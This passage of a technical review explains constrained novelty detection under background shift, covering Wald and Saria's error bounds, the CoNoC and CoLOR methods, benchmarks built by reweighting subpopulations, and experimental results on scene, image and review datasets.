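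The limit does not protect known subtypes that are rarer than β, so the guarantees also need the scarcity assumption.

### Deriving the error bound

Let f be the fraction of known target inputs that h flags, and r the fraction of novel inputs that it flags. Its error on the target is

R(h) = (1 − α)f + α(1 − r)

The learner cannot measure f or r, but it can measure the total share flagged:

α(h) = (1 − α)f + αr

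Solving the second equation for αr and substituting it into the first gives

R(h) = α − α(h) + 2(1 − α)f

The factor of 2 appears because a false alarm is an error and also raises α(h) without finding a novel input.

The remaining unknown is f. The learner can measure β(h), the corresponding rate on the source. By the earlier definition of the divergence d, with its limit on source alarms set to β(h), f is at most β(h) + d/2, so

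R(h) ≤ α − α(h) + 2(1 − α)β(h) + (1 − α)d

The detector from the 1,000-image example provides a check. It flagged 63 of 70 novel images and 93 of 930 known ones, so its error was 100 out of 1,000, or 0.10. Suppose that it flagged 1% of the source, all of it banquet halls, and that d is 0.18. The bound is then

0.07 − 0.156 + 2 × 0.93 × 0.01 + 0.93 × 0.18 = 0.10

which equals the actual error.

The derivation comes from Wald and Saria's supplement, where the final line is looser because it also doubles d. Their main text omits the factor of 2 on β(h), and the resulting bound can fail. If nothing has shifted and a detector flags 10% of both the source and the known target, then d is zero and the error is 0.10. The derived bound gives 0.10, but the main text's bound gives 0.007.

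The bound explains the form of the rule. Flagging more of the target lowers the first part, α − α(h). Limiting β(h) lowers the next term and restricts which detectors count towards d.

### What a finite sample guarantees

In practice, the learner applies the rule to n_S source examples and n_T target examples. Let h* be the available detector with the lowest target error, and ĥ the detector that the rule selects. Wald and Saria prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ,

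R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 4ε + 2(β − β(h*)) + C_S + C_T + √(2 ln(1/δ)) · (1/√n_S + 1/√n_T)

Here ε is an assumed upper limit on the divergence. The theorem also requires a high enough β:

β ≥ β(h*) + C_S/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n_S))

The terms in the error guarantee have different causes:

- R(h*) is the error of the best available detector. It is zero if that detector separates known from novel inputs perfectly.
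- 4ε is the cost of background shift among events that are rare in the source. More data do not reduce it.
- 2(β − β(h*)) is the cost of setting the limit above the false positive rate of the best detector.
- C_S and C_T are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the available models can fit random labels on samples of these sizes. They are larger for more flexible models and usually shrink as the samples grow.
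- The last term covers chance differences between the samples and the distributions they came from. To halve it, the learner needs four times as much data from both source and target.

The proof first uses the requirement on β to ensure that, with high probability, h* stays within the limit on the source sample as well as on the full distribution. Since ĥ flags the most target examples of any detector within the limit, it flags at least as many as h*. The formula R(h) = α − α(h) + 2(1 − α)f then converts this comparison of flagged shares into a comparison of errors.

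Replacing f with the source false positive rate introduces an error of at most d/2 for each of the two detectors. After doubling, the total is at most 2ε, so the theorem's 4ε is larger than necessary. The proof also has a small gap, because a detector that meets the limit on the sample may flag slightly more than β of the full source distribution. The assumption about divergence should therefore hold slightly above β too.

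The guarantee needs a lot of data when the novel class is rare. Suppose a perfect detector exists, ε is zero, and there are 10,000 examples from each dataset. With δ = 0.01, the guarantee holds with probability 96%. The requirement on β makes it at least 0.015, so the third term is at least 0.030. The sampling term is 0.061, so the two terms add up to at least 0.091, before adding the complexity terms. If α is 0.07, a detector that never flags anything has an error of 0.07, which is already less than the sum of those two terms. With a million examples from each dataset, the same two terms would add up to about 0.009.

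As the source sample grows, the user can move β closer to β(h*). If the complexity terms also vanish and ε is zero, the error of ĥ approaches that of h*. Wald and Saria contrast this with methods that first solve a harder problem, such as clustering the data or estimating a density ratio, and lack a comparable guarantee. Their guarantee assumes that the learner solves the constrained problem exactly, which a neural network trained on smooth approximations may not do.

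### How CoNoC applies the rule

Wald and Saria built the training algorithm CoNoC (constrained novel category detection) around this rule. They found that optimising the rule directly gave poor results. Every source example is correctly labelled "known", but maximising the flagged share trains the model to call every target example novel, including those from known categories. A flexible model can memorise these wrong labels, as a plain domain discriminator can.

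CoNoC therefore swaps the objective and the constraint. For a candidate share a, it solves

minimise β(h) subject to α(h) ≥ a

The model must flag at least a share a of the target examples, but the constraint does not specify which ones. Minimising false positives on the source leads the model to favour inputs that are rare or absent there.

The swap does not change the best solution if a is chosen correctly. Suppose the best detector under the original rule flags 8% of the target. With a = 0.08, a solution to the swapped problem flags at least as much of the target as that detector and no more of the source, so it also solves the original problem. The right value of a is not known in advance, so CoNoC tries several.

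For each candidate, CoNoC combines the objective and the constraint in a Lagrangian, a single function with an adjustable penalty λ ≥ 0:

L(h, λ) = average log loss on the source + λ · (a − average of σ(h(x)) over the target)

The log loss penalises the model for flagging source examples, especially when it does so confidently. The sigmoid σ turns the model's raw score into a number between 0 and 1. The average of these numbers approximates the share of examples flagged, but unlike a count it changes smoothly, so gradient methods can optimise it.

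Training alternates between two updates. One changes the model to reduce L. The other raises λ when the approximate share is below a and lowers it when the share is above a, but never below zero. If a is 0.05 and the model flags only 0.02 of the target, the bracket is 0.03 and the growing penalty pushes the model to flag more.

CoNoC then applies the original rule to held-out validation data. It selects the model that flags the most target examples while flagging less than a fraction β of the source, with β = 0.01 in the experiments. It uses the same criterion to decide which stage of each training run to keep. The following figures illustrate the choice for 1,000 validation images from each dataset:

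| Candidate share | Source images flagged | Target images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 51 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 98 |
| 0.15 | 24 | 149 |
| 0.20 | 71 | 203 |

CoNoC would select the model for 0.10, because the next two exceed the limit of 10 source images. The 98 images it flags give an estimate of 0.098 for α. If the true value is 0.07, at least 28 of the flagged images are known images. The estimate is correct only when the number of false alarms equals the number of missed novel images.

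### How CoLOR extends the method

CoNoC trains a separate model for each candidate share, which takes a lot of compute for a large network. It also only separates novel inputs from known ones and doesn't classify the known ones. Chaudhari and colleagues address both problems with CoLOR (constrained learning for open-set recognition).

CoLOR is one network with several outputs, called heads. The heads share a representation, the features that the earlier layers extract from an input. The network has one classification head for each known class and one novelty head for each candidate share. With two known classes and ten candidates, it has 12 heads.

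Its loss adds classification to the Lagrangian from CoNoC:

L = average over the source of [classification loss + Σₐ log loss of novelty head a] + Σₐ λₐ · (a − average of σ(hₐ(x)) over the target)

The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy on the source labels. Each novelty head hₐ has its own penalty λₐ, because each head must flag a different share of the target. All the heads influence the shared features.

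Chaudhari and colleagues print the constraint as an upper limit on the flagged share. A detector that flags nothing would meet that constraint and have no source false positives, so the method needs a lower limit, as written here.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the source and target data into training and validation sets.
2. Train the classification and novelty heads together, either with the whole network or on top of a pretrained one.
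3. For each novelty head, measure the shares of the source and target validation sets that it flags.
4. Keep the classification heads and the novelty head that flags the most target data with a source false positive rate below β.

The researchers add two layers to a pretrained network. The first learns the shared features and the second contains the heads. In deployment, the selected novelty head flags novel inputs, and the classification heads assign each remaining input to a known class.

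Sharing the features saves computation because one training run covers every candidate. Chaudhari and colleagues also suggest that learning both tasks together produces simpler features that work better on new data. Their experiments support this, but they have no theory to explain it and leave that to future work.

The constraint does not correct the classification heads for background shift, because those heads still learn from source labels. If the probability of "shopping" given an ambiguous image changes, their prediction can be wrong even when the novelty head works perfectly. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest combining CoLOR with domain adaptation methods that make the classifier more robust. A user would need to check that the method suits the shift.

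### Choosing β and the candidate shares

The best value of β depends on how closely the novel class resembles past data. In experiments on mouse cells, where a classifier trained with novelty labels was nearly perfect, Wald and Saria got better results with β below 0.01. With large values, the results became noisier and fell to about the level of a domain discriminator. On intensive-care records, where a classifier trained with novelty labels was far from perfect, lowering β did not help.

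Chaudhari and colleagues also use 0.01 for every dataset without tuning it. They describe this value as well within the bounds they calculated from the theory of Wald and Saria. But the theorem's minimum β depends on the sample size. Even if the best detector has no source false positives and the complexity term is ignored, β = 0.01 with δ = 0.01 requires about 23,000 source examples. The value is better seen as a practical default, and Chaudhari and colleagues leave the selection of β to future work.

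The validation set also limits how small β can usefully be. With 1,000 source images, a β of 1% corresponds to ten images, but a β of 0.1% corresponds to one, so a single unusual image could determine which head the algorithm selects.

CoLOR uses candidate shares of 0.02 and then 0.05 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. Chaudhari and colleagues chose the lower end because the methods they compared with CoLOR failed when the novel class made up less than 1% of the target. They stopped at 0.45 because an operator could find a class that common by inspecting random examples. At that share, a random sample of ten images would contain at least one novel image more than 99% of the time.

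Gaps between the candidate values of α can affect the threshold. If α is 0.07, a sample of 1,000 images contains 70 novel ones. The head for 0.05 can meet its constraint by flagging 50 of them, but the head for 0.10 has to flag at least 30 known images as well. Chaudhari and colleagues found only minor differences when they varied the spacing, although the scores they compared depend partly on how the images are ranked, not just on one threshold.

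They recommend choosing the range by simulation. An operator can treat a known class as novel, mix it into the target data in several proportions, and see which ones the method can detect. The result will be too optimistic if the real novel class is harder to distinguish than the simulated one.

### Comparison with a domain discriminator in a simple model

The theory of Wald and Saria is not very informative for networks with more parameters than training examples, because such networks can fit almost any labels and the complexity terms are large. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore study a simple case, a linear model with one known class and more dimensions than examples.

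The source examples are centred at μ, the known target examples at −μ, and the novel examples at −η, where μ and η are at right angles. The length of μ, r_μ, sets the size of the background shift, and the length of η, r_η, sets the strength of the novel signal. Each example also has random noise of length about 1. Because the data has many dimensions, a linear model can memorise an example through its noise.

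The comparison uses the shortest weight vector w that meets each method's conditions:

| Method | Source examples | Target examples |
|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | w · x ≤ −1 | w · x ≥ 1 |
| Constrained rule | w · x ≤ 0 | w · x ≥ 1 |

The only difference is that the constrained rule does not require a margin on the source examples. In this simplified version, both methods must flag every target example in the training data, including the known ones, whereas CoLOR must flag only a chosen share of them.

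Theorem 1 states that, under certain conditions, the domain discriminator has an AUROC below 0.5 and the constrained rule has one above 0.9. In the main text of the paper's newest version, however, the conditions still cannot all hold. With N_T target examples, of which N_T,0 are known, and N examples in total, they include

r_η ≥ 16/√N_T,  r_μ ≤ ½√N_T,0,  r_η/r_μ ≤ 4/N

Multiplying the last two conditions gives r_η ≤ 2√N_T,0 / N. Since N_T,0 and N_T are both at most N, this bound is at most 2/√N_T, which contradicts the first condition. The theorem as stated therefore never applies.

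The appendix replaces the limit on r_η/r_μ with one that can be met, but only if fewer than one in 65,536 target examples is novel. One half of the proof concerns the domain discriminator. It constructs a classifier that uses the background shift to separate the known examples and memorises the few novel ones through their noise. This classifier ranks unseen examples badly, but the proof shows that it is shorter than any classifier that ranks them well, so the discriminator will not rank them well.

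The second half of the proof is meant to show the reverse for the constrained rule, but it wrongly treats the signals from known and novel examples as if they cancelled. This makes classifiers that rank badly seem much longer than they are. With 100,000 target examples, one of them novel, the proof implies that such a classifier must have a length of at least 107. But a classifier with a length of only about 1 can use the shift to flag the 99,999 known examples and memorise the novel one. This classifier meets all the conditions of the constrained rule and still ranks new novel examples below known ones.

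A direct calculation shows when the constrained rule does help. When the number of dimensions is very large, the noise vectors are almost at right angles to one another and to both signals. The average score for new examples from either target group is then close to

s / (1 + s)

For novel examples, s is the number of novel training examples times r_η² under both methods. For known target examples, s is r_μ² times the number of training examples that the classifier can fit better by using the shift. These are the known target examples under the constrained rule, while the domain discriminator adds every source example because it must also classify each of those with a margin.

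Suppose there are 9,000 source examples, 900 known target examples and 100 novel ones, with r_μ = 0.1 and r_η = 0.5. The average scores are:

| Method | New known target examples | New novel examples |
|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Constrained rule | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The constrained rule ranks the novel examples higher, and the discriminator ranks them lower. As the number of dimensions grows, the noise in the scores shrinks, and the AUROC approaches 1 for the constrained rule and 0 for the discriminator.

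In this example, the constrained rule ranks the groups correctly when r_η is more than 3 times r_μ, while the discriminator does so only when r_η is about 10 times r_μ. Below both thresholds, both methods rank the groups wrongly. The conditions in the appendix require r_η to be far smaller than r_μ, so both methods fail under them. The simple model therefore supports a narrower claim than the theorem: removing the margin on source examples reduces the incentive to learn the background shift, but the novel signal still has to outweigh the shift among the known target examples.

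## Creating background shift in benchmarks by reweighting subpopulations

To test a method under background shift, researchers need to know which target inputs are novel and how the known subtypes have changed. Deployment data rarely come with this information. Researchers therefore create the shift themselves, starting from a dataset with two levels of labels, such as "flower" and "tulip". The usual recipe has five steps:

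1. Choose a novel class and set all its examples aside.
2. Divide each remaining class into its subtypes.
3. Choose a fraction f for each subtype. Send that fraction of its examples, picked at random, to the source and the rest to the target.
4. Add novel examples to the target until they make up the desired share, α.
5. Hide the subtype labels in the source and all labels in the target, but keep a copy for scoring.

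If subtype i has cᵢ examples, its shares of the known data are

γᵢ = fᵢcᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼcⱼ in the source

γ̂ᵢ = (1 − fᵢ)cᵢ / Σⱼ (1 − fⱼ)cⱼ in the target

These are the weights in the mixture formula given earlier. Splitting each subtype at random keeps its input distribution the same on both sides of the split, so only the weights change.

Researchers must also tune the method without target labels, because an operator facing a new class has none. Garg and colleagues build their validation data the same way as their training data, without target labels. They note that open-set domain adaptation methods instead use labelled target data to decide when to stop training.

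### A worked split

CIFAR100 has 20 broad classes, each with five subtypes and 500 training images per subtype. The following split of the class "aquatic mammals" uses fractions chosen for illustration:

| Subtype | Sent to source | Source images | Target images | Share of class in source | Share of class in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 90% | 450 | 50 | 36% | 4% |
| Dolphin | 70% | 350 | 150 | 28% | 12% |
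| Otter | 50% | 250 | 250 | 20% | 20% |
| Seal | 30% | 150 | 350 | 12% | 28% |
| Whale | 10% | 50 | 450 | 4% | 36% |
| Total | | 1,250 | 1,250 | 100% | 100% |

If three other classes are split in the same way, the source and the target each have 5,000 known images. Each class makes up a quarter of the known images in both sets, so there is no label shift among them to correct. Adding 376 rocket images to the target gives an α of 0.07.

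The change in the known classes involves many more images than the novel class does. Turning the source mix into the target mix would mean replacing 48% of the known images. In a target sample of 1,000 images, that is about 446 of the 930 known images, compared with 70 rockets.

The fractions also determine how a domain discriminator would ideally score each subtype. If the discriminator trains on all the images, that score is 1 − f, so beavers would score 0.1, whales 0.9 and rockets 1. By choosing f, researchers can therefore control how close a known subtype's ideal score is to that of a novel class.

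### How researchers built the datasets

Chaudhari and colleagues built three benchmarks in this way, two from images and one from text. Wald and Saria built two, one from measurements of mouse cells and one from hospital records.

| Dataset | Known classes | Hidden subtypes | Novel class | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | Groups of indoor scenes | Eight kinds of scene per group | A group of natural outdoor scenes | 0.06–0.08 |
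| CIFAR100 | Four groups of animals and flowers | Five kinds per group | A kind from another group | 0.05–0.10 |
| Amazon Reviews | Five product categories | Positive and negative reviews | A sixth category | 0.07–0.32 |
| Tabula Muris | All other cells, as one class | Cell types | One cell type | 0.01–0.24 |
| MIMIC-III | All other admissions, as one class | Phenotypes (types of illness) | One phenotype | About 0.075 |

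**SUN397** is a collection of scene photographs labeled at three levels. The top level separates indoor, natural outdoor and man-made outdoor scenes. The middle level contains groups such as "shopping and dining" and "workplace", and the bottom level contains specific scenes such as bakeries. Chaudhari and colleagues used indoor groups as the known classes, chose eight specific scenes at random from each group, and varied their proportions. The novel classes were middle-level groups of natural outdoor scenes, such as "mountains, hills, desert, sky".

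For CIFAR100, they kept the frequencies of the broad classes fixed, as in the worked split, so the shift occurs entirely within classes. They list the known classes as aquatic mammals, flowers, fishes and birds, although CIFAR100 has no broad class for birds. The novel classes in their results are baby, man, butterfly, rocket and streetcar, which are single subtypes and therefore narrower than the known classes.

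In **Amazon Reviews**, the classes are product categories such as "Digital Music" and "Software", and the proportions of positive and negative reviews change. Chaudhari and colleagues counted ratings below three stars as negative and those above three as positive, and discarded the rest. They also capped the training data at 500 reviews per sentiment in each category, because the original data were heavily skewed. Every category contains both sentiments, whereas each kind of flower belongs to only one class. If negative reviews become more common in every category, a domain discriminator can detect the whole shift from negative tone alone.

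MIMIC-III contains records of intensive-care patients, and one admission can have several phenotypes. Wald and Saria first put every admission with the novel phenotype in the target. They then went through the other phenotypes in order, splitting only the admissions not yet assigned. A phenotype's final split can therefore differ from the fraction drawn for it. Suppose 1,000 admissions have pneumonia and 400 of them also have heart failure, which comes earlier in the order. If the source fractions are 0.2 for heart failure and 0.9 for pneumonia, the source receives 80 + 540 = 620 of the pneumonia admissions, or 62% instead of 90%.

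This procedure also makes the novel class harder to separate, because a patient with the novel phenotype may have pneumonia too and so resemble many patients in the source.

### Why the source fractions start at 0.1

Wald and Saria drew each source fraction uniformly at random between 0.1 and 1. The lower limit preserves support overlap, because with a fraction of zero, a known subtype would appear only in the target, just like a novel class.

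The upper limit needs no such margin, because overlap allows a subtype to disappear from the target.

The lower limit still allows large shifts. If the fractions average 0.55, a subtype with a fraction of 0.1 has its share of the known data multiplied by

(0.9 / 0.45) / (0.1 / 0.55) = 11

The limit also keeps the ideal discriminator score of every known subtype at or below 0.9, while novel inputs score 1. However, it guarantees only a minimum proportion of each subtype in the source. A cell type with 30 cells could have as few as three in the source, and some of those may go into the validation set.

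### The same cells with and without type labels

Tabula Muris shows how the learner's labels determine the kind of shift. Garg et al. and Wald and Saria both changed the proportions of cell types without changing the cells within each type.

Garg and colleagues gave the learner the class labels, so their problem is label shift with a novel class. Wald and Saria hid the cell types from the learner and treated all the known cells as one class, so their problem is background shift.

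Results from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even though the cells come from the same collection. The novel share also differed: it was 0.64 for Garg and colleagues but at most 0.24 for Wald and Saria.

### Controls

A poor score on a shifted benchmark could mean only that the novel class is hard to detect. To isolate the effect of the shift, researchers can repeat the experiment on an unshifted split, with the same subtype proportions in the source and target. In the worked example, they would send 250 images of each subtype to the source, which keeps its total at 1,250. Chaudhari and colleagues report unshifted versions of SUN397 and CIFAR100. The novel share should also stay the same, because AUPRC depends on it. It stayed the same in their SUN397 experiments with a ResNet50 network, but in CIFAR100 it was 0.05 without the shift and averaged 0.07 with it. That difference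 alone would raise the AUPRC of a random ranking from about 0.05 to 0.07.

One random split may produce a mild shift or affect only subtypes that are easy to recognise, so it helps to repeat the split. Chaudhari and colleagues made five random splits for each novel class, which gave 15 runs on SUN397, 25 on CIFAR100 and 30 on Amazon Reviews. Wald and Saria ran eight trials on Tabula Muris with novel classes of different sizes, and 15 on MIMIC-III with the same novel phenotype and a new shift each time. The runs on a dataset are not independent, because they reuse many of the same examples. The 15 runs on SUN397 also cover only three novel classes, so their spread is weak evidence of how a method would perform on a fourth.

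The size of the shift also varies between draws, especially with few subtypes. If a dataset has many subtypes of equal size, Wald and Saria's procedure typically changes about 45% of the known mix, close to the 48% in the worked split. With two subtypes, such as positive and negative reviews, two similar fractions would produce almost no shift. Reporting the percentage changed in each run would show whether a method did well because it handled the shift or because the shift was small.

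A large novel class makes the task easier, partly because it accounts for more of the difference between source and target. Chaudhari and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for concentrating on large novel classes. In their own Amazon Reviews experiments, the novel class's share of the target, α, still ranges from 0.07 for "Software" to 0.32 for "Musical Instruments", so AUPRC figures for the two categories are not directly comparable. One overview table in their paper swaps the α values for Amazon Reviews and CIFAR100. Wald and Saria left out novel classes that made up less than 0.2% of the target because every method performed poorly on them, so their results do not apply to the very first cases of a new disease.

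The oracle described earlier, a check model trained with labels for the novel class, tests whether that class is separable from the rest of the data. Chaudhari and colleagues set the standard for the oracle at an AUROC and an AUPRC above 0.98. Amazon Reviews falls short of this, which is unsurprising because a short review such as "Works well and arrived on time" could describe almost any product. On Tabula Muris, Wald and Saria's check models had AUROCs of about 0.97 to 0.99.

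A high AUROC alone is weak evidence of separability. If the novelty scores of known and novel inputs follow two normal curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.98 means that a threshold that flags 1% of known inputs flags only about 72% of novel ones. With α at 0.07, about one in six flagged inputs would be known, and the AUPRC would be well below 0.98. Requiring a high AUPRC as well is a much stricter test, if the novel class is as rare in the check as in the experiment.

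The check model cannot confirm support overlap, because it could separate rockets from whales perfectly even if the source contained no whales. Researchers have to verify overlap by counting the source examples of each subtype.

### Comparison with other benchmarks

BREEDS is a family of benchmarks that groups ImageNet classes into broader ones and uses different subtypes in the source and the target. For instance, a "dog" class might contain poodles in the source and dalmatians in the target. This tests whether a classifier can generalise to new subtypes, but it violates overlap, because the source contains no dalmatians, just as it contains no examples of a novel animal. Garg and colleagues used Entity30, a BREEDS benchmark, but split each broad class at random, which removed the change of subtypes and left only label shift.

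COCOShift is a synthetic benchmark that places objects from one image collection on landscapes from another. Researchers can control how strongly particular objects are correlated with particular landscapes. It is suited to testing whether a detector mistakes an unusual backdrop for a new object, whereas reweighting tests whether the detector mistakes a known subtype that has become more common for a new class. Overlap holds in COCOShift only if the combinations of known objects and landscapes in the target also occur in the source.

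Photo-to-sketch benchmarks change the appearance of every known class. Office-Home includes several styles of image, and VisDA moves from synthetic images to real ones. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that if a method succeeds on such a narrow range of shifts, its performance on others remains uncertain. Conversely, a method that handles reweighted photographs may fail on sketches.

With reweighting, researchers know exactly what changed and can check the assumptions behind a guarantee. They can also use the hidden labels to count false alarms by subtype. If a detector flags most whales but few beavers, the cause is probably the increased share of whales. A single AUROC for all known images would not reveal this.

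### What random reweighting leaves out

Every known subtype in the target also appears in the source. In deployment, a new subtype may appear, such as when a shop of an unfamiliar kind opens or a hospital starts to admit patients from a new specialty. Researchers could test this case by placing one subtype only in the target and reporting its false alarms separately.

The images within each subtype do not change either, because both halves come from the same collection. A real hospital, however, might replace its laboratory equipment in the same month that its mix of patients changes.

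Independent random draws also rarely produce coordinated changes. When a pandemic stops planned surgery, all groups of surgical patients shrink together. If eight such groups each have their own random fraction, the chance that all eight are above the midpoint of 0.55 is 1 in 256. Coordinated changes may be harder for a domain discriminator, because a single feature, such as whether the admission was planned, can separate much of the source from the target.

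The shift in these benchmarks is also unrelated to the novel class, whereas in the earlier example of patients with a cough, a pandemic can cause both the shift and the novel class. To include this case, researchers would have to choose each subtype's fraction based on how closely the subtype resembles the novel class.

Most changes in deployment are also more gradual than a single before-and-after split. A benchmark could raise the share of whales from 4% to 36% in eight monthly steps and introduce rockets in the fifth month. Researchers could then measure how many false alarms a detector raises before the rockets arrive and how long it then takes to detect them, neither of which they could measure with a single target sample.

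Finally, a model's pretraining data may include the "novel" class. For SUN397, Chaudhari and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include "alp", "valley", "lakeside" and "bakery", although they describe the categories of the two datasets as completely different. The network had therefore already learned to recognise mountains, which probably made them easier to detect than an unfamiliar class would be.

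The problem is harder to assess with CLIP, a model trained on a large, unpublished collection of images and captions. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose a truly novel class without access to a model's pretraining data, although some of their experiments use CLIP. They suggest building a benchmark around models trained on public collections such as LAION, which researchers can search for the supposedly novel class. Their CIFAR100 experiments avoid the problem for the methods whose networks they trained from scratch. Wald and Saria also avoid it, because they trained a small neural network on the cell data and a linear model on the hospital records.

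## What the experiments show about reliability under background shift

The most informative test uses SUN397, a set of scene photographs, because Chaudhari and colleagues ran each method on it with and without a change in subtype proportions. The novel outdoor scenes made up about 7% of the target in both versions.

### Scene photographs with and without the shift

The comparison included CoLOR and nine other methods:

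| Method | Trains on | How it looks for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | Source and target | Learns to tell source images from target images |
| uPU | Source and target | Treats target images as novel, then corrects for the known ones among them |
| PULSE | Source and target | Corrects for label shift, then separates known from novel images |
| BODA | Source and target | Adds an "unknown" output and pushes each target image towards it or towards a known class |
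| ANNA | Source and target | Finds unlabelled content inside source images and uses it as examples of novelty |
| SHOT | Source, then target | Adapts a finished source classifier to the target and flags uncertain images |
| ARPL | Source | Learns what lies outside each known class and flags images that resemble it |
| CAC | Source | Gathers each known class around an anchor point and flags images far from every anchor |
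| ZOC | Neither | Uses CLIP to compare an image with the names of the known classes and with other suggested names |

The next table gives average scores without and then with the shift. Apart from ZOC, the methods used a ResNet50 network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.81 |
| ANNA | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.60 |
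| Domain discriminator | 1.00 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 0.54 | 0.86 → 0.68 |
| BODA | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| ZOC | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| uPU | 0.99 → 0.76 | 0.94 → 0.21 | 0.72 → 0.40 |
| SHOT | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.18 → 0.22 |
| CAC | 0.88 → 0.80 | 0.29 → 0.18 | 0.84 → 0.68 |
| PULSE | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.78 → 0.65 |
| ARPL | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.20 → 0.12 | 0.80 → 0.60 |

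Without the shift, the discriminator detects the novel class almost perfectly. With the shift, its AUPRC averages 0.54, ranging from 0.40 for mountains and deserts to 0.73 for forests and fields. The AUPRC of uPU, which also depends on comparing source with target, drops even more, while CoLOR's drops by only 0.08. In the main comparison, which leaves out ANNA, SHOT and ZOC, CoLOR has the highest AUPRC in 14 of 15 runs, and the discriminator has it in the other.

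The shift does not explain every low score, since ARPL, CAC and PULSE had AUPRCs of only 0.20 to 0.29 even without it. The unshifted split satisfies PULSE's label-shift assumption, so its low score there must have another cause, such as its training settings. Chaudhari and colleagues also tested the simplest source-only score, the classifier's highest class probability, with α around 0.05. Its AUROC was close to chance both with the shift (0.56 to 0.58) and without it (0.58 to 0.59).

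ZOC's performance barely changes because ZOC never learns from the source images, so their proportions cannot influence its scores. The shift can affect performance only by changing which known images appear in the target. But ZOC's AUPRC is low in both versions.

These scores come from the detailed tables in the paper's appendix. A summary table in the main text gives different unshifted scores for four methods. Its figures for the discriminator, uPU and BODA match results from a different network, and its SHOT figures repeat those for ARPL. These errors make BODA's AUPRC appear to rise from 0.24 to 0.45 under the shift, although it hardly changed, and make the discriminator's OSCR appear to fall by 0.31 instead of 0.18. They do not affect the comparison between CoLOR and the discriminator on AUROC or AUPRC.

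### Known-class accuracy and pretrained features

OSCR cannot exceed accuracy on the known classes, so CoLOR's OSCR of 0.92 without the shift means its accuracy was at least 92%. Under the shift, its accuracy fell to 83%. Most of its loss in OSCR therefore came from confusing one indoor class with another, not from missing outdoor scenes.

Chaudhari and colleagues repeated the experiment with features from a large CLIP model. The table gives results under the shift:

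| Method | AUPRC, ResNet50 | AUPRC, CLIP | Known-class accuracy, ResNet50 | Known-class accuracy, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 0.91 | 0.95 | 83% | 98% |
| Domain discriminator | 0.54 | 0.87 | 75% | 97% |
| CAC | 0.18 | 0.79 | 85% | 98% |
| PULSE | 0.15 | 0.60 | 82% | 97% |
| BODA | 0.45 | 0.38 | 70% | 75% |
| Source classifier alone | – | – | 72% | 97% |

Better features offset much of the damage from the shift for most methods. The discriminator with CLIP features came close to CoLOR with ResNet50 features, and CAC's AUPRC more than quadrupled. An operator who can use a strong pretrained network may therefore gain more from changing the features than from changing the detection method. The shift still lowered the discriminator's AUPRC with CLIP features, which was 1.00 without the shift.

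High accuracy on the known classes did not guarantee good novelty detection. With ResNet50, CAC was the most accurate classifier, but its AUPRC was only 0.18. The discriminator was ten percentage points less accurate but had three times the AUPRC.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute CoLOR's higher accuracy than a source classifier alone to learning classification and novelty detection together. CAC weakens that explanation, because it reached 85% accuracy by training only on the source. There is better evidence that joint training improves novelty detection, at least with ResNet50 features. With those features, CoLOR had an AUPRC of 0.91, compared with 0.80 for a version without the classification heads. With CLIP features, the reduced version did slightly better than the full method, at 0.97 against 0.95.

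### Small images and product reviews

CoLOR's advantage is smaller on the other two datasets. The table gives average scores under background shift, with the number of runs each method won in brackets, out of 25 on CIFAR100 and 30 on Amazon Reviews. nnPU is a variant of uPU that keeps its error estimate from becoming negative. On Amazon Reviews, the two behaved identically and shared their wins.

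| Method | CIFAR100 AUROC | CIFAR100 AUPRC | CIFAR100 OSCR | Amazon AUROC | Amazon AUPRC | Amazon OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 0.77 (10) | 0.33 (15) | 0.59 (7) | 0.79 (16) | 0.54 (21) | 0.56 (10) |
| Domain discriminator | 0.70 (3) | 0.24 (2) | 0.51 (1) | 0.72 (1) | 0.43 (0) | 0.50 (0) |
| uPU | 0.67 (1) | 0.18 (1) | 0.49 (0) | 0.76 (4) | 0.51 (7) | 0.54 (5) |
| nnPU | 0.67 (1) | 0.20 (2) | 0.48 (1) | 0.76 (4) | 0.51 (7) | 0.54 (5) |
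| ARPL | 0.76 (8) | 0.18 (4) | 0.61 (7) | 0.70 (1) | 0.27 (0) | 0.56 (4) |
| PULSE | 0.72 (0) | 0.17 (0) | 0.62 (6) | 0.63 (1) | 0.21 (0) | 0.53 (4) |
| BODA | 0.57 (0) | 0.09 (0) | 0.60 (3) | 0.66 (2) | 0.28 (1) | 0.56 (7) |
| CAC | 0.69 (2) | 0.15 (1) | 0.55 (0) | 0.70 (5) | 0.30 (1) | 0.49 (0) |

On CIFAR100, where the networks were not pretrained, CoLOR had the highest average AUPRC, but PULSE, ARPL and BODA all had a higher average OSCR. ARPL also had a higher AUROC than CoLOR for three of the five novel classes (baby, man and butterfly), while CoLOR's lead came from rockets and streetcars.

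Even the best AUPRC in this comparison, 0.33, is too low for an operator to trust the alarms.

The shift hurt performance less on CIFAR100 than on SUN397. The discriminator's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and CoLOR's from 0.80 to 0.77, while ARPL's and PULSE's each fell by 0.01. Without the shift, the discriminator and CoLOR had the same average AUPRC, 0.29. CoLOR's AUPRC was higher with the shift, but α was also higher, and a higher α raises AUPRC by itself.

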